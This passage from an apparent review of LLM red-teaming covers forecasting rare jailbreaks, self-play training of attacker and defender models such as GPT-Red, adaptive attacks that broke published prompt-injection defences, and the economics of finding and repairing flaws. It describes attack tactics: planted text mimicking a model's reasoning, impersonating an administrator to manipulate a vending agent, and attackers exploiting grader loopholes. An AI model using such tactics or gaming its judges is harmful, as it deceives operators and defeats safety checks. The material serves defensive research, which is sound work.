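When fitted to at most 100 attempts, the model predicted results for 10,000. But Biroli tested it only on open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly by adding noise to the numbers that represent the text inside them, which an outsider cannot do to a commercial chatbot. A check with altered characters supported the same structure. For a large commercial model, a developer would do well to calculate both forecasts and plan for the higher success rate.

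### Forecasting rare failures

A deployed model answers far more prompts than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, forecast the worst of them from a small sample. They first estimate the probability p that each test prompt produces a particular harmful output, even if p is far too small for the output to show up in a few tries. They then convert each p into a score,

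ψ = −ln(−ln p),

and fit a straight line to the ten highest scores. Extreme-value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the score of the worst prompt in n rises roughly in proportion to ln n.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has p = 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has p = 10⁻⁴. The tenfold increase in prompts cut the size of the exponent by a third, from 6 to 4, and under the straight-line rule each further tenfold increase does the same. The worst prompt in 10,000 has an exponent of about 2.67 in size, so it fails about 1 time in 460, and the worst in 100,000 fails about 1 time in 60. A developer who tested 1,000 prompts once each would probably have seen no failure.

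Jones and colleagues tried this on requests about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, using 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast p was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but some errors were so large that the average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of 50. About 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, compared with 72% for a method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

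Most of these tests measured the chance of one exact harmful sentence, which is quick to compute. A smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku counted any answer that contained a key term for the substance. In 75% of cases, the method correctly predicted whether the worst prompt would work more than half the time.

Harm can also come from many prompts that each rarely work. If a million prompts each have a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful answer, there is a 63% chance of at least one such answer. Jones and colleagues therefore also forecast this combined risk, and found that it can be high even when no single prompt reliably produces a harmful answer.

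### Dividing the testing budget

These estimates can help a developer decide where to test next. Böhme noted that Google's fuzzing service gave each of its more than 50 projects roughly equal time, although some searches stopped making progress within hours and others kept making progress for days.

A bandit rule divides the budget as results come in. A common version, called UCB, gives the next attempt to the technique with the highest value of

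success rate so far + √(2 ln t / nₖ),

where t is the total number of attempts and nₖ is the number made with technique k. The second term is large for techniques with few attempts. Suppose technique A has succeeded in 30 of 100 attempts and technique B in 2 of 10. Their scores are 0.61 and 1.17, so B gets the next attempt despite its lower success rate.

If every success is rewarded, however, the rule tends to repeat what already works. Suppose that after 1,000 attempts each, technique A has had 300 successes in five families, all seen many times, and technique B has had 20 successes, ten of which are the only ones in their families. The Good-Turing estimate of the chance that the next attempt finds a new family is zero for A and 1% for B, so a developer looking for flaws to patch should choose B. The developer also has to keep updating these estimates, because a technique's yield falls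 as it uses up its families. Standard bandit guarantees assume that average rewards stay fixed.

Jones and colleagues used their forecasts for a similar choice, in which a red team could generate prompts with a cheap model or fewer, better ones with an expensive model. Across 223 settings, the forecast picked the better option 63% of the time, while always choosing the more frequent winner would have been right 54% of the time. The forecast was right 79% of the time when the results differed by more than a factor of 100. The overall benefit was modest, but the forecast did best when a wrong choice would have mattered most.

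Majumdar and Chavan cite two examples of diversity-seeking search. Curiosity-driven search rewards an automated attacker partly for attempts unlike its earlier ones. Rainbow teaming keeps a grid, for instance with types of harm along one side and styles of attack along the other, and tries to fill every cell with a strong attack. But two attacks can look very different and still need only one patch, and a full grid covers only the harms and styles its designers thought of.

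### Combining discovery methods

Developers usually combine automated tests, human red teams and incident reports. Majumdar and Chavan work out when such a mixture is enough. Suppose the developer picks one method per round, choosing method k with probability αₖ, and that method finds a particular open attack x with probability at least pₖ(x). The chance of finding x in that round is then at least

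q(x) = Σₖ αₖ pₖ(x).

As with a single method, the developer will eventually close x with probability 1 if patches last and the values of q(x) over all future rounds add up to infinity. For each attack, at least one method's own contributions must add up to infinity, but it can be a different method for different attacks.

The sum can stay finite if the only suitable method gets a shrinking share of the testing. Suppose only human testers can find x, and they have a 20% chance of finding it in a full month of work. If they get half of the testing time in the first month, a quarter in the second, an eighth in the third and so on, their work adds up to one month in total, so the chance that they ever find x is at most 20%.

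The formula does not apply to methods that run at the same time. Two methods that each have a 50% chance of finding x have a 75% chance together if they are independent, but only 50% if they always find the same attacks. A second automated tool built on the same language model may therefore add little to the first.

### How long a jailbreak takes

Public contests and bounties show how well outside attackers do in practice. If all attempts against a given model were equally likely to succeed, then at the success rates in the contest reported by Dziemian and colleagues, an attacker would have an even chance of succeeding within about eight attempts on the most vulnerable model and 138 on the most resistant.

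Bug bounties usually reveal dates but not effort. Babo reported a bypass of OpenAI's first patch less than four weeks after OpenAI's notice of the fix, but those dates do not show how many hours he spent or how many other people tried and failed. Without knowing the effort, a developer can learn little from a period without reports. If skilled participants had spent 3,000 hours without success, and success were equally likely in every hour, the developer could be 95% confident that the rate was below about one success per 1,000 hours. If nobody had tried, the lack of reports would give no such limit.

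The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, measures the effort needed to jailbreak them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two models released six months apart and finds a 40-fold difference in the expert effort required for certain kinds of malicious request. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* describes this as a rise from minutes to several hours in the time needed to find a universal jailbreak, one that gets round a model's safety rules in general. The institute has still found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested.

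The most recent figure is similar. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reported in May that the institute's red team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. Against another system, the team used an algorithm that sent thousands of questions until the model gave instructions for a lethal mixture.

These times vary widely between developers and between kinds of request. *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk by the head of the red team, reports that some developers' latest models take about 30 minutes to jailbreak and others about five hours. Developers have concentrated on a subset of misuse, and requests outside it can take as little as ten minutes. The 40-fold increase is therefore good evidence that targeted work on safeguards is effective, but a single pair of models does not establish an industry-wide trend.

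The hours also measure only the time to the first discovery. Once someone publishes a universal jailbreak, others can copy it in minutes. Many people can also start searching at once after release, so a jailbreak that takes experts six hours to find may be found sooner. If each team's chance of success stayed constant over time and one team took six hours on average, the first of ten independent teams would succeed after 36 minutes on average. Real teams learn as they go, so searching in parallel would probably help ten new teams less than this calculation suggests.

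### Attackers do not sample like the red team

Sampling estimates apply to further draws from the same source. The 0.8% in the opening example is the chance that the red team's next attempt exposes a new family, and it may not hold for an attacker, who chooses attempts differently.

Suppose a red team has a one-in-a-million chance per attempt of trying a certain attack. It will probably not see that attack even in 500,000 attempts, but an attacker who has studied the agent's email tool might think of it on the first day. The Good-Turing estimate would still be correct for the red team, but it would be almost useless for predicting what this attacker will do.

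Part of the guarantee would still hold if there were a limit on how much the attacker's choice of attacks differed from the red team's. If the attacker were at most ten times as likely as the red team to try any given attack, the chance that its next attempt would expose a new family would be at most 8%. At a factor of 100, the bound is 80%, and above 125 it exceeds 100% and is uninformative. The factor is infinite for any attack that the attacker might try but the red team never would.

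Forecasts of repeated attempts may also fail when attackers change their requests or methods. Feng and colleagues warn that their fitted curve describes one set of requests and one attack method, and may change if either does. Biroli's model excludes attacks that use each answer to improve the next attempt, which is how a skilled person works. Jones and colleagues assume that test prompts and later prompts come from the same source, but acknowledge that real adversaries may adapt to the model.

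Instead of sampling, a red team can search for the strongest attack or train a model to do so. This brings its attempts closer to those of a motivated attacker, but the results can no longer be used to estimate how common a flaw is. Jones and colleagues note that such a search may find failures too rare to ever matter in use, and may miss others because it covers the wrong area or stops at an attack that is good but not the strongest.

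They also suggest running their forecasts on live traffic, which would bring real attackers' prompts into the sample. A developer could then see the highest probability of a harmful answer rise and act before one appeared. This works best against attackers who experiment on the live product. An attacker who prepares an attack on a private copy of an open model and sends it to the product only once adds nothing to the sample until the attack arrives.

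## Training attacker and defender models against each other

A language model that writes attacks can replace a list of attacks. It gives every possible text some probability, so it covers more prompts than anyone could list, although nearly all of them have a probability close to zero. Reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, can shift probability towards prompts that get harmful answers. The attacker then chooses a model instead of a prompt, and the defender chooses which model to deploy. Researchers call it self-play when they train the two models against each other.

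### Adding strategies one at a time

Nobody can list all possible models either. Double oracle is an algorithm for zero-sum games with too many strategies to list. It starts with a few strategies for each player and repeats three steps:

1. Solve the small game in which the players may use only those strategies.
2. Find each player's best response to the other's solution, searching all possible strategies.
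3. Add the best responses to the small game.

The algorithm stops when neither player's best response improves on the current solution. That solution is an equilibrium of the full game, because neither player could gain by switching to a strategy that was left out.

Suppose there are 100 attack families and the defender can check for one of them per session. If an attack isn't blocked, the defender loses 1 for spam, 4 for deletion, 5 for data theft and at most 2 for any of the other 97 families. The attacker gains whatever the defender loses. In the table, exploitability is the sum of what each player could gain by switching to its best response.

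| Round | Attacks in the small game | Checks in the small game | Defender's loss | Exploitability | Added next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | spam | spam | 0 | 5 | theft attack |
| 2 | spam, theft | spam | 5 | 5 | theft check |
| 3 | spam, theft | spam, theft | 0.83 | 3.17 | deletion attack |
| 4 | spam, theft, deletion | spam, theft | 4 | 4 | deletion check |
| 5 | spam, theft, deletion | spam, theft, deletion | 2.22 | 0 | nothing |

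In round 3 the defender appears to lose only 0.83, but it would lose 4 to an attacker who deleted files. By round 5 it checks for theft in 5/9 of sessions and for deletion in 4/9, and loses 2.22 to either attack. The other 97 families never enter the small game. Exploitability rose between rounds 3 and 4, so a defender who stops early can't assume the latest solution is the best so far.

### The Red Teaming Game

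*Evolving Diverse Red-team Language Models in Multi-round Multi-agent Games* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2023) applies this idea to conversations. In its Red Teaming Game, an attacking model and a defending model take turns writing a sentence, and each generates its sentence one token at a time. A separate toxicity model scores the defender's answers. The attacker's payoff is the total toxicity over the conversation and the defender's is the negative of that, so the game is zero-sum.

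The GRTS algorithm starts with one attacker model and one defender model. In each round, it uses reinforcement learning to train a new attacker against a mixture of the existing defenders, and a new defender against a mixture of the existing attackers. It adds both to the existing models, fills in a table of how toxic the conversations between each attacker and each defender become, and solves that table as a small zero-sum game. The solution gives the mixtures for the next round.

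New attackers also earn a bonus for attacks that differ in meaning from those of earlier attackers. Ma and colleagues wanted to avoid the narrow range of attacks that results from training against a fixed defender. In an earlier experiment they cite, 54.7% of the questions from an attacker trained that way were about stealing and 23.1% were about killing.

Ma and colleagues prove that the mixtures approach an approximate Nash equilibrium if, among other conditions, the diversity bonus fades to zero. The proof assumes that each new model is close to a best response. In the 100-family example, the computer can find a best response by checking every family. Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a best response. When a run finds no better attack, the defenders may be strong or the training may have been weak.

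Measured exploitability has the same weakness because it includes only the improvements that training found. If the search in the example always missed deletion, the algorithm would still stop at an apparent equilibrium, and an attacker could delete files without facing any checks.

### Three games with different orders of play

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a single model for both roles. In the paper's method, Self-RedTeam, the model first acts as the attacker and rewrites a harmful or harmless request, then acts as the defender and answers the rewritten version. The attacker tries to get a harmful answer to a harmful request or a needless refusal of a harmless one. Neither role sees the other's reasoning.

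They prove that the defender answers every prompt safely at a Nash equilibrium of a zero-sum game in which an unsafe answer earns the defender −1, a safe answer earns at least 0, and a refusal earns exactly 0. Suppose the defender gave an unsafe answer to some prompt at equilibrium. The attacker could send that prompt every time, leaving the defender with −1. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the defender must already be getting −1. But the defender could get 0 by refusing everything, so this could not be an equilibrium.

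The proof assumes the defender always answers a given prompt the same way, but language models sample their answers. Suppose the attacker has two prompts. The first asks for a weapon, and the best safe answer is a refusal worth 0. The second has a helpful, safe answer worth 1, but the defender gives it only half the time and otherwise gives a harmful answer worth −1. Both prompts then yield 0 on average, so an attacker who always sends the first gains nothing by switching. The defender always refuses the first prompt and has no reason to change its answer to the second, which the attacker never sends. This is a Nash equilibrium, even though the defender would answer the second prompt harmfully half the time.

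*MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) notes that Self-RedTeam guarantees safety only in expectation. It uses a stricter solution, subgame-perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give its best answer to every possible prompt, including those the attacker never sends. If a refusal is always worth at least 0, the defender never gives an answer worth less than 0, because refusing would be better.

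This argument doesn't use the attacker's payoffs, so at such an equilibrium the defender would be safe whatever the attacker wanted. But the defender reaches that equilibrium only by finding the best answer to every prompt, which is what the training is meant to do.

In both of these games the attacker sends a prompt first and the defender replies. *Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) makes the defender the leader in each turn after the attacker's opening prompt. The defender anticipates what the attacker will send next when choosing a reply, because a reply that is safe now can help the attacker later. For example, a defender that steers a dangerous question towards a safer topic may give the attacker material for a follow-up.

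Deploying a model commits the defender in all three games, whatever the order of messages, because it fixes how the defender will respond to every prompt before anyone writes one. In a zero-sum game, though, committing first gives the defender no more than its Nash payoff.

| Method | Order of messages | Solution | What holds at the solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-RedTeam (Liu and colleagues) | attacker, then defender | Nash equilibrium | average reward of at least 0 on every prompt |
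| MAGIC (Wen and colleagues) | attacker, then defender | subgame-perfect equilibrium | every answer has a reward of at least 0 |
| Purple Agent (Han and Zhu) | defender, then attacker, after an opening prompt | local approximation to a Stackelberg equilibrium | few nearby prompts succeed on average |

### Searching the tree of conversations

Han and Zhu's defence, the Purple Agent, simulates an attacker to find dangerous prompts before a real attacker does. It uses a search method from robot navigation. The agent keeps a tree of prompts, generates a random new one, finds the prompt in the tree closest to it in meaning, and writes another prompt between the two. If the model refuses, that branch ends. The agent stores every jailbreak it finds, real or simulated, and blocks later prompts close to any of them.

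The agent aims for what Han and Zhu call a local ε-equilibrium, in which prompts near the current one succeed at an average rate of at most ε. This is weaker than the usual definition, which limits what the attacker can gain from its best alternative. If 5 of 100 nearby prompts always work and the rest never do, the average is only 0.05, but an attacker who finds one of those five succeeds.

On DeepSeek-V3, a search guided by earlier successes found an average of 79.0 jailbreaks in 200 rounds without the defence and 39.4 with it. With a simpler search, the average fell from 54.4 to 13.3. However, the attacker in these tests used the same kind of search as the defender's simulation and didn't try to evade the blocking rule. Han and Zhu infer from the small number of blocks that the defence would disturb ordinary use very little, but they report no test on harmless requests.

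### What "safe" means in the theorems

All these games define safety by a judge's score, and their theorems count any answer with a non-negative score as safe. If the judge misclassifies a harmful answer as helpful and gives it 0.5, a defender at equilibrium will choose that answer over a refusal that scores 0, and the theorems will still hold.

A model that refuses everything also satisfies both safety theorems without any training. It does as well as any defender can in Han and Zhu's game, because only a jailbreak lowers the defender's payoff. Self-RedTeam and MAGIC therefore penalise refusals of harmless requests, so someone has to decide which requests are harmless.

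Self-RedTeam uses a classifier to judge whether the attacker's rewritten prompt is harmful. If the classifier mistakenly labels a harmful prompt harmless, the defender loses reward for refusing it. MAGIC avoids this error by using the original request's label, which stays the same after rewriting. But its formula rewards the attacker for turning a harmful request into a harmless one, because the defender loses points for correctly answering it. Self-RedTeam discourages this by rewarding the attacker for keeping the original intent.

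### Why training may stop short of equilibrium

Liu and colleagues state that their theorem describes an equilibrium but does not guarantee that training reaches one. Wen and colleagues consider an exact equilibrium intractable for large language models, so they train the defender against a frozen attacker, then the attacker against a frozen defender, and repeat.

Alternating in this way can lead to cycling. Suppose the defender can check for spam or file deletion, but not both, and always responds to the attacker's last move. It checks for spam, so the attacker deletes files. When the defender switches to checking for deletion, the attacker returns to spam, and the cycle repeats. Small updates can reduce this problem. So can training against a mixture of past opponents, which is one reason to keep a population.

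In Self-RedTeam, the defender gave harmless answers to its own attacker nearly 100% of the time, but when Liu and colleagues tested the trained models with other automated attackers, the attacks sometimes succeeded. X-Teaming, which plans an attack over several turns, succeeded against the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model 76% of the time before training and 66% afterwards. The success rate of PAIR, which repeatedly refines a single prompt, fell from 21.8% to 10.8%.

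On one set of disguised harmful requests, self-play reduced a Qwen model's rate of harmful answers from 74.2% to 37.2%, while training on fixed attacks reduced it to 50.5%. Both training methods included ordinary examples to keep the model useful in conversation, and its compliance with harmless requests hardly changed.

Self-play also produced more varied attacks. When Liu and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed defender, 86.3% of its attacks used one tactic. In self-play, no tactic accounted for more than 30%. But attacks can become less varied over time even when the defender adapts. This happened in *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026), where Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues alternated between training separate attacker and defender models, using a different reinforcement-learning method. Two published remedies failed to fix the problem, and the researchers warn that the loss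 of variety may leave the defender weak against unfamiliar attacks.

### GPT-Red

OpenAI has run self-play on a much larger scale. GPT-Red, the automated attacker it described in July 2026, started as a copy of GPT-5.5. According to Wallace and colleagues, training GPT-Red used about as much compute as the reinforcement learning for OpenAI's recent production models.

The attacker could change only a small part of what the defender read, and could not change privileged files such as the user's standing instructions to the agent. It usually saw the user's latest message and the text it was going to alter. It could also try a limited number of attacks on the defender. After each trial, it sometimes saw everything the defender did, and often saw the probability the defender assigned to each token.

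Each round of training went as follows:

1. The system drew a task, a defender, a place for the attack and a goal, such as making the agent delete a directory.
2. The attacker tried out attacks on that defender and submitted one.
3. Automated checks gave the attacker a reward of 0 if the attack broke the rules.
4. The defender carried on with its task, with the attack in place.
5. The attacker earned a reward if it reached its goal, and the defender earned one if it resisted the attack and finished the user's task. Both models then learned from the result.

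The rewards for prompt injection are not always zero-sum. If the attack fails but the defender also fails at its task, neither side achieves what it is rewarded for. Liu and colleagues' theorem therefore doesn't cover this game. For jailbreaks, the rewards are directly opposed. A grader scores how close the defender's answer is to the most harmful answer possible, and the attacker is rewarded for raising that score and the defender for lowering it.

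In early runs with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks. OpenAI found that training against many defenders, each robust to different attacks, encouraged the attacker to look for each one's weaknesses. In one experiment with nine frozen defenders, attacks that succeeded against one often did not fully transfer to the others. Training against many defenders is the same idea as the populations in GRTS, but Wallace and colleagues do not describe solving for an equilibrium mixture of models.

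A smaller self-play experiment also gives some evidence that training did not cycle through the same strategies. Later versions of the attacker were almost always better than earlier ones at breaking every saved version of the defender. An attacker that adapted only to the latest defender would have lost some of its ability to break the old ones.

GPT-Red found an attack in which the planted text imitates the defender's own reasoning, so the defender treats the instructions as part of that reasoning. It also attacked a vending machine business that a language model ran in OpenAI's office. After practising in a simulation, it posed as an administrator and achieved all three of its goals: cutting the price of an expensive item to $0.50, ordering an item worth over $100 to sell for $0.50, and cancelling another customer's order.

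### How GPT-Red compares with people

Wallace and colleagues compared GPT-Red with human attackers on scenarios from the contest that Dziemian and colleagues reported, with GPT-5.1 as the defender. GPT-Red succeeded in far more scenarios than the people did. GPT-5.5, which had no special training as an attacker, roughly matched the people when it wrote a single attack without testing it, and did considerably better when it could test attacks on the defender first. Rapid testing, as well as self-play, may therefore explain some of GPT-Red's advantage over people.

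GPT-Red also did better than GPT-5.5 when both could test their attacks. In ten separate tasks on stealing data from a coding agent, both made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. Wallace and colleagues caution that the contest result doesn't show that GPT-Red is better than people in general.

### How well GPT-5.6 resists

OpenAI used attacks from GPT-Red to train GPT-5.6, and then measured the result in several ways.

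| Test of GPT-5.6 | Result |
|---|---|
| New attacks by GPT-Red in a copy of the contest's scenarios | attacks succeeded less than 4% of the time |
| Strong attacks, datasets and a whole area of work kept out of training | model resisted between just over 50% and 89%, depending on the test |
| Attacks written by people in the 2025 contest | model resisted all of them, after OpenAI corrected one grading error |
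| Attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | model resisted 95.9%, compared with 5.2% for GPT-5.1 |

OpenAI made all of these measurements itself. They show a large improvement over earlier models, but the 4% figure doesn't describe GPT-5.6's resistance in general. The second row includes attacks that OpenAI kept for testing because they had worked especially well, so a higher failure rate is unsurprising. That row also includes unfamiliar kinds of tasks, where failures are more worrying.

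Even at a 4% success rate, a persistent attacker would have about a 50% chance of succeeding within 17 attempts if the attempts were independent. But OpenAI ran this exercise without the other safeguards used in its products, so attacks on the products should succeed less often.

The tests also leave out an important kind of attacker, one that can adapt to GPT-5.6 but wasn't used to train it. The contest's human attacks date from 2025, so they weren't written with GPT-5.6 in mind. GPT-Red could revise its attacks after trying them on GPT-5.6, but it had also generated the attacks GPT-5.6 trained on, so a good result against it is weaker evidence than one against a different attacker.

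### Adaptive attacks on published defences

Stronger tests have overturned many earlier claims of robustness. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) is the twelve-defence study that *AutoPI* cites. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and Milad Nasr later worked on GPT-Red.

The researchers attacked each defence with a method that could adapt to it. Their automated attackers propose prompts, score the results and use the promising prompts to write better ones. One version uses the target's gradients, which show how small changes to the input would change the output. Another trains a language model by reinforcement learning, and a third has a language model rewrite and recombine successful prompts. The researchers also held a contest with over 500 human participants.

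Two of the defences try to keep a model focused on the user's request, by marking trusted text or by repeating the request after any untrusted text. Standard attacks from a public test set succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them. The adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both, and the human participants found 265 successful attacks on one and 178 on the other. The winning attacks often presented the malicious task as a step the agent had to complete before it could do what the user wanted, and emphasising the user's request does little to stop such an attack.

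A third defence adds a computer-optimised instruction to the prompt to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement-learning attacker got past it 98% of the time and the gradient method 96%. Across these prompt-based defences, Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the kinds of attack that worked with and without the defence.

Nasr and colleagues gave attackers a great deal of computing power because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken, however much computing it took. They argue that a defence should not count as secure if a cluster of graphics processors can break it within 24 hours. That is a sensible standard for a claim of robustness, but it doesn't predict how many attackers would make the effort. A thief who expects to gain $50 won't rent a cluster for a day, while an intelligence service might. The success rates also can't be used to rank the defences,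 because they were tested on different tasks.

Three of the twelve defences had trained models on existing attacks. Self-play should do better, because the attacks change as the defender improves. But training ends when the developer releases the model, and attackers can then study a fixed defender. Liu and colleagues' tests with X-Teaming and PAIR partly simulate such an attacker, since both methods adjust to the target's answers. However, neither was designed to defeat Self-RedTeam, and Nasr and colleagues criticise researchers for testing defences with general-purpose attacks that they haven't adapted to the defence.

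*The Attacker Moves Second* came out before GPT-5.6, so it doesn't show whether that model would also fail. A comparable test would train a new attacker against the finished GPT-5.6 and have skilled people attack it too. GPT-Red trained against models up to GPT-5.5 and could only adjust its prompts when attacking GPT-5.6.

### What the attacker learns to value

Self-play replaces the attacker's unknown payoffs with a reward that the developer chose, so the real payoffs remain unknown. In the Red Teaming Game, the attacker learns to produce whatever a toxicity model scores highly. In Self-RedTeam and MAGIC, a safety classifier supplies the reward, and GPT-Red is rewarded for reaching goals that OpenAI set.

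This substitution can be reasonable if the game is zero-sum. The trained attacker represents a saboteur who wants to do as much harm as possible, and the defender learns something like a maximin strategy. But the reward has to reflect how much each attack would harm the defender. If the judge in the spam and deletion example counted each attack as one failure, the defender would divide its checks equally and lose 2 against an attacker who deletes files, compared with 0.8 under the maximin strategy. A developer that rewards all successes equally may also spend too much of its limited training effort on harmless pranks.

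Rewarding every success equally can also steer the attacker model away from what a thief would do. Suppose one technique obtains low-value files in 60% of attempts and another obtains passwords in 20%. An attacker model that earns 1 for either will favour the first. A thief who values the files at 1 and the passwords at 10 would favour the second, because its expected value is 2 per attempt, compared with 0.6 for the first. Self-play would then give the defender more practice against the attack that is less valuable to a thief.

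Attackers also learn to exploit the judge's mistakes. In one of OpenAI's training tasks, the defender had instructions never to use certain symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, which the automatic grader counted as a violation. Wallace and colleagues report that their attackers often exploit ambiguous cases like this one, which earn a full reward in training but would be of no use to a thief.

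Bullwinkel and colleagues had similar problems with both the attacker and the defender. Their attackers often answered the harmful request themselves instead of writing a prompt to make the defender answer it, so the researchers gave no reward for prompts that looked like finished answers. They also cancelled the defender's reward if it replied to an English request in another alphabet, because this could fool the judge. These rules cover only loopholes that someone had noticed or foreseen.

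Judges' errors do not explain all the gains from self-play. Liu and colleagues trained one model with a different safety classifier as the judge, and it beat the version trained with the original classifier on 8 of 11 safety measures, even though the original classifier scored some of them. Their trained models also improved on benchmarks that use neither classifier. This is good evidence that the models learned more than how to satisfy a particular judge, but the judges and benchmarks all measure harmful answers to requests, not whether a defender has become better at protecting a mailbox.

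GPT-Red can pursue goals it did not see in training, so a developer can use it to compare several types of attacker. The developer could tell one copy to steal passwords, another to delete files and a third to send spam, and limit each copy to the effort such an attacker would plausibly make. The results would show which types the model being tested can withstand, but not how common each type is.

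## How much to spend on finding flaws and on repairing them

Automated testing on the scale of GPT-Red is expensive, so a developer has to decide whether it is worth the price and how much money to keep for repairing flaws that attackers find before the developer does.

### Spending against a fixed threat

The usual starting point is the model of Gordon and Loeb (2002), in *The Economics of Information Security Investment*. Suppose somebody is certain to try to steal a user's mail through an AI agent, the attempt has a 50% chance of success, and a theft costs the developer $1 million. If spending z dollars lowers the chance of success to 0.5/(1 + z/100,000), the developer should minimise

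z + 500,000/(1 + z/100,000).

The best z is about $124,000, which lowers an attack's chance of success to 22%. That is about a quarter of the $500,000 the developer would expect to lose without extra protection. Gordon and Loeb prove that, for two broad classes of such functions, a firm should never spend more than 1/e, or about 37%, of its expected loss. For one of the classes, it should spend the most on moderately vulnerable systems, because very vulnerable ones cost too much to protect.

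These models assume that every extra dollar helps a little, which isn't true when a patch is only half finished, and they exclude catastrophic losses. They also hold the probability of an attempted attack fixed, so a better defence never deters attackers.

### An attacker who weighs the cost

*Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (Ebel and Mitra, 2022; journal version 2024) models an attacker who responds to the defence. The attacker sees the chance s that a single attempt succeeds and decides how many attempts to make. In one example, a breach is worth $100,000 to the attacker and costs the defender the same amount, and each attempt costs the attacker $10,000. The attacker makes no attempts once s is below about 9.5%. Ebel and Mitra call the cost of lowering s to that level the price of deterrence.

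A partial improvement can lead an attacker to make more attempts. By their formulas, an attacker whose chance of success per attempt is s = 80% makes about 1.7 attempts on average, while one with a 24% chance makes about 3.7, because a single attempt is no longer likely to be enough. The chance of a breach still falls, from 94% to 63%, but by much less than it would if the number of attempts stayed the same.

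The best amount for the defender to spend therefore changes abruptly with s. In this example, a defender whose system starts at s = 79% should spend about $90,000 to deter the attacker completely, while one whose system starts at 81% should spend nothing. The $90,000 is far above the 37% ceiling, which does not apply once attackers respond.

### The race to find a flaw

Both models let the defender buy only one kind of protection. Majumdar and Chavan's model separates finding flaws before attackers do from repairing the damage afterwards. It concerns how much this work is worth, whereas their coverage theorems concern whether a defender eventually patches everything.

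One flaw exists, and both sides look for it. The defender finds and fixes it at rate m, so it would take 1/m units of time on average if nobody else were looking. The attacker chooses an amount of effort a and finds the flaw at rate ra, where r is its productivity. Both waiting times are exponential, which means that the chance of success in the next hour doesn't depend on how long the search has lasted. The attacker gets there first with probability

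ra/(ra + m).

It can then use the flaw until the defender repairs it, which takes 1/μ on average. If a working exploit is worth v per unit of time and each unit of effort costs c, the attacker's expected payoff is

(v/μ) × ra/(ra + m) − ca.

A little more effort raises the expected gain by vrm/(μ(ra + m)²) per unit and costs c per unit. The attacker stops adding effort when the two are equal, which gives

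ra + m = √(θm/μ), where θ = vr/c.

The best response is therefore a = (√(θm/μ) − m)/r, or zero if that is negative. It is zero exactly when

mμ ≥ θ.

This is the deterrence condition. A high θ describes an attacker who gains a lot from an exploit, searches well or pays little for the search. If the attacker is not deterred, substituting its best response into the first formula gives a compromise probability of

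1 − √(mμ/θ).

In Majumdar and Chavan's main example, θ = 4 and the defender starts with m = μ = 1. The attacker wins the race half the time and then keeps the exploit for one unit of time on average. The defender loses 8 per unit of time that the exploit lasts, which averages 4 per flaw.

### Five ways to spend

The defender can raise m at a price of κ per unit and μ at a price of η per unit. In the example it minimises

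κ(m − 1) + η(μ − 1) + (8/μ)(1 − √(mμ/4))

as long as mμ is at most 4. Beyond that point the attacker has already given up and further spending is wasted. Depending on the two prices, the defender should buy nothing, discovery only, repair only, some of both, or enough to deter the attacker. The table gives one example of each. Expected compromise time is an average over all flaws, including those the defender finds first, and total cost is spending plus expected loss.

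| Best plan | κ | η | m | μ | Compromise probability | Expected compromise time | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 3 | 8 | 1 | 1 | 50% | 0.50 | 4.00 |
| Discovery only | 1.5 | 6 | 1.78 | 1 | 33% | 0.33 | 3.83 |
| Repair only | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.65 | 36% | 0.22 | 3.03 |
| Some of both | 1.5 | 2 | 1.089 | 1.633 | 33% | 0.204 | 3.03 |
| Deterrence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 0% | 0 | 1.00 |

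Deterrence is the best plan here if discovery costs at most 1 or repair costs at most 0.25. Spending nothing is best if discovery costs at least 2 and repair costs at least 6.

The fourth row is a case that Majumdar and Chavan work out. Write s for √(mμ/θ), the probability that the defender wins the race. One more unit of discovery then reduces the expected loss by L/(2θs), where L is the defender's loss per unit of compromise time. The defender buys discovery until this equals κ, so

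s = L/(2κθ) = 8/(2 × 1.5 × 4) = 2/3,

and the compromise probability is 1/3. The same reasoning for repair gives μ = √(L(1 − s/2)/η) = 1.633, and m = θs²/μ = 1.089. Expected compromise time is (1/3)/1.633, or 0.204.

At these prices, the cheapest deterrent has m = 2.31 and μ = 1.73 and costs 3.43. The defender does better by spending 1.40, mostly on repair, and accepting an expected loss of 1.63. Spending a little on discovery lowers the defender's total cost by less than 0.003 compared with spending on repair alone. A developer with roughly these prices would therefore lose almost nothing by leaving its red team as it is.

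Majumdar and Chavan also simulated the race by drawing random waiting times. With repair only, for example, attackers won 35.9% of the simulated races, compared with 35.8% according to the formulas. Because the simulations use the same assumptions as the formulas, they check the algebra but not whether real attackers behave this way.

### Shorter compromises that are just as frequent

If the price of repair falls from 4 to 2 while discovery still costs 1.5, the defender raises μ from 1.15 to 1.63 and lowers m from 1.54 to 1.09. The compromise probability stays at exactly 1/3, but expected compromise time falls from 0.29 to 0.20.

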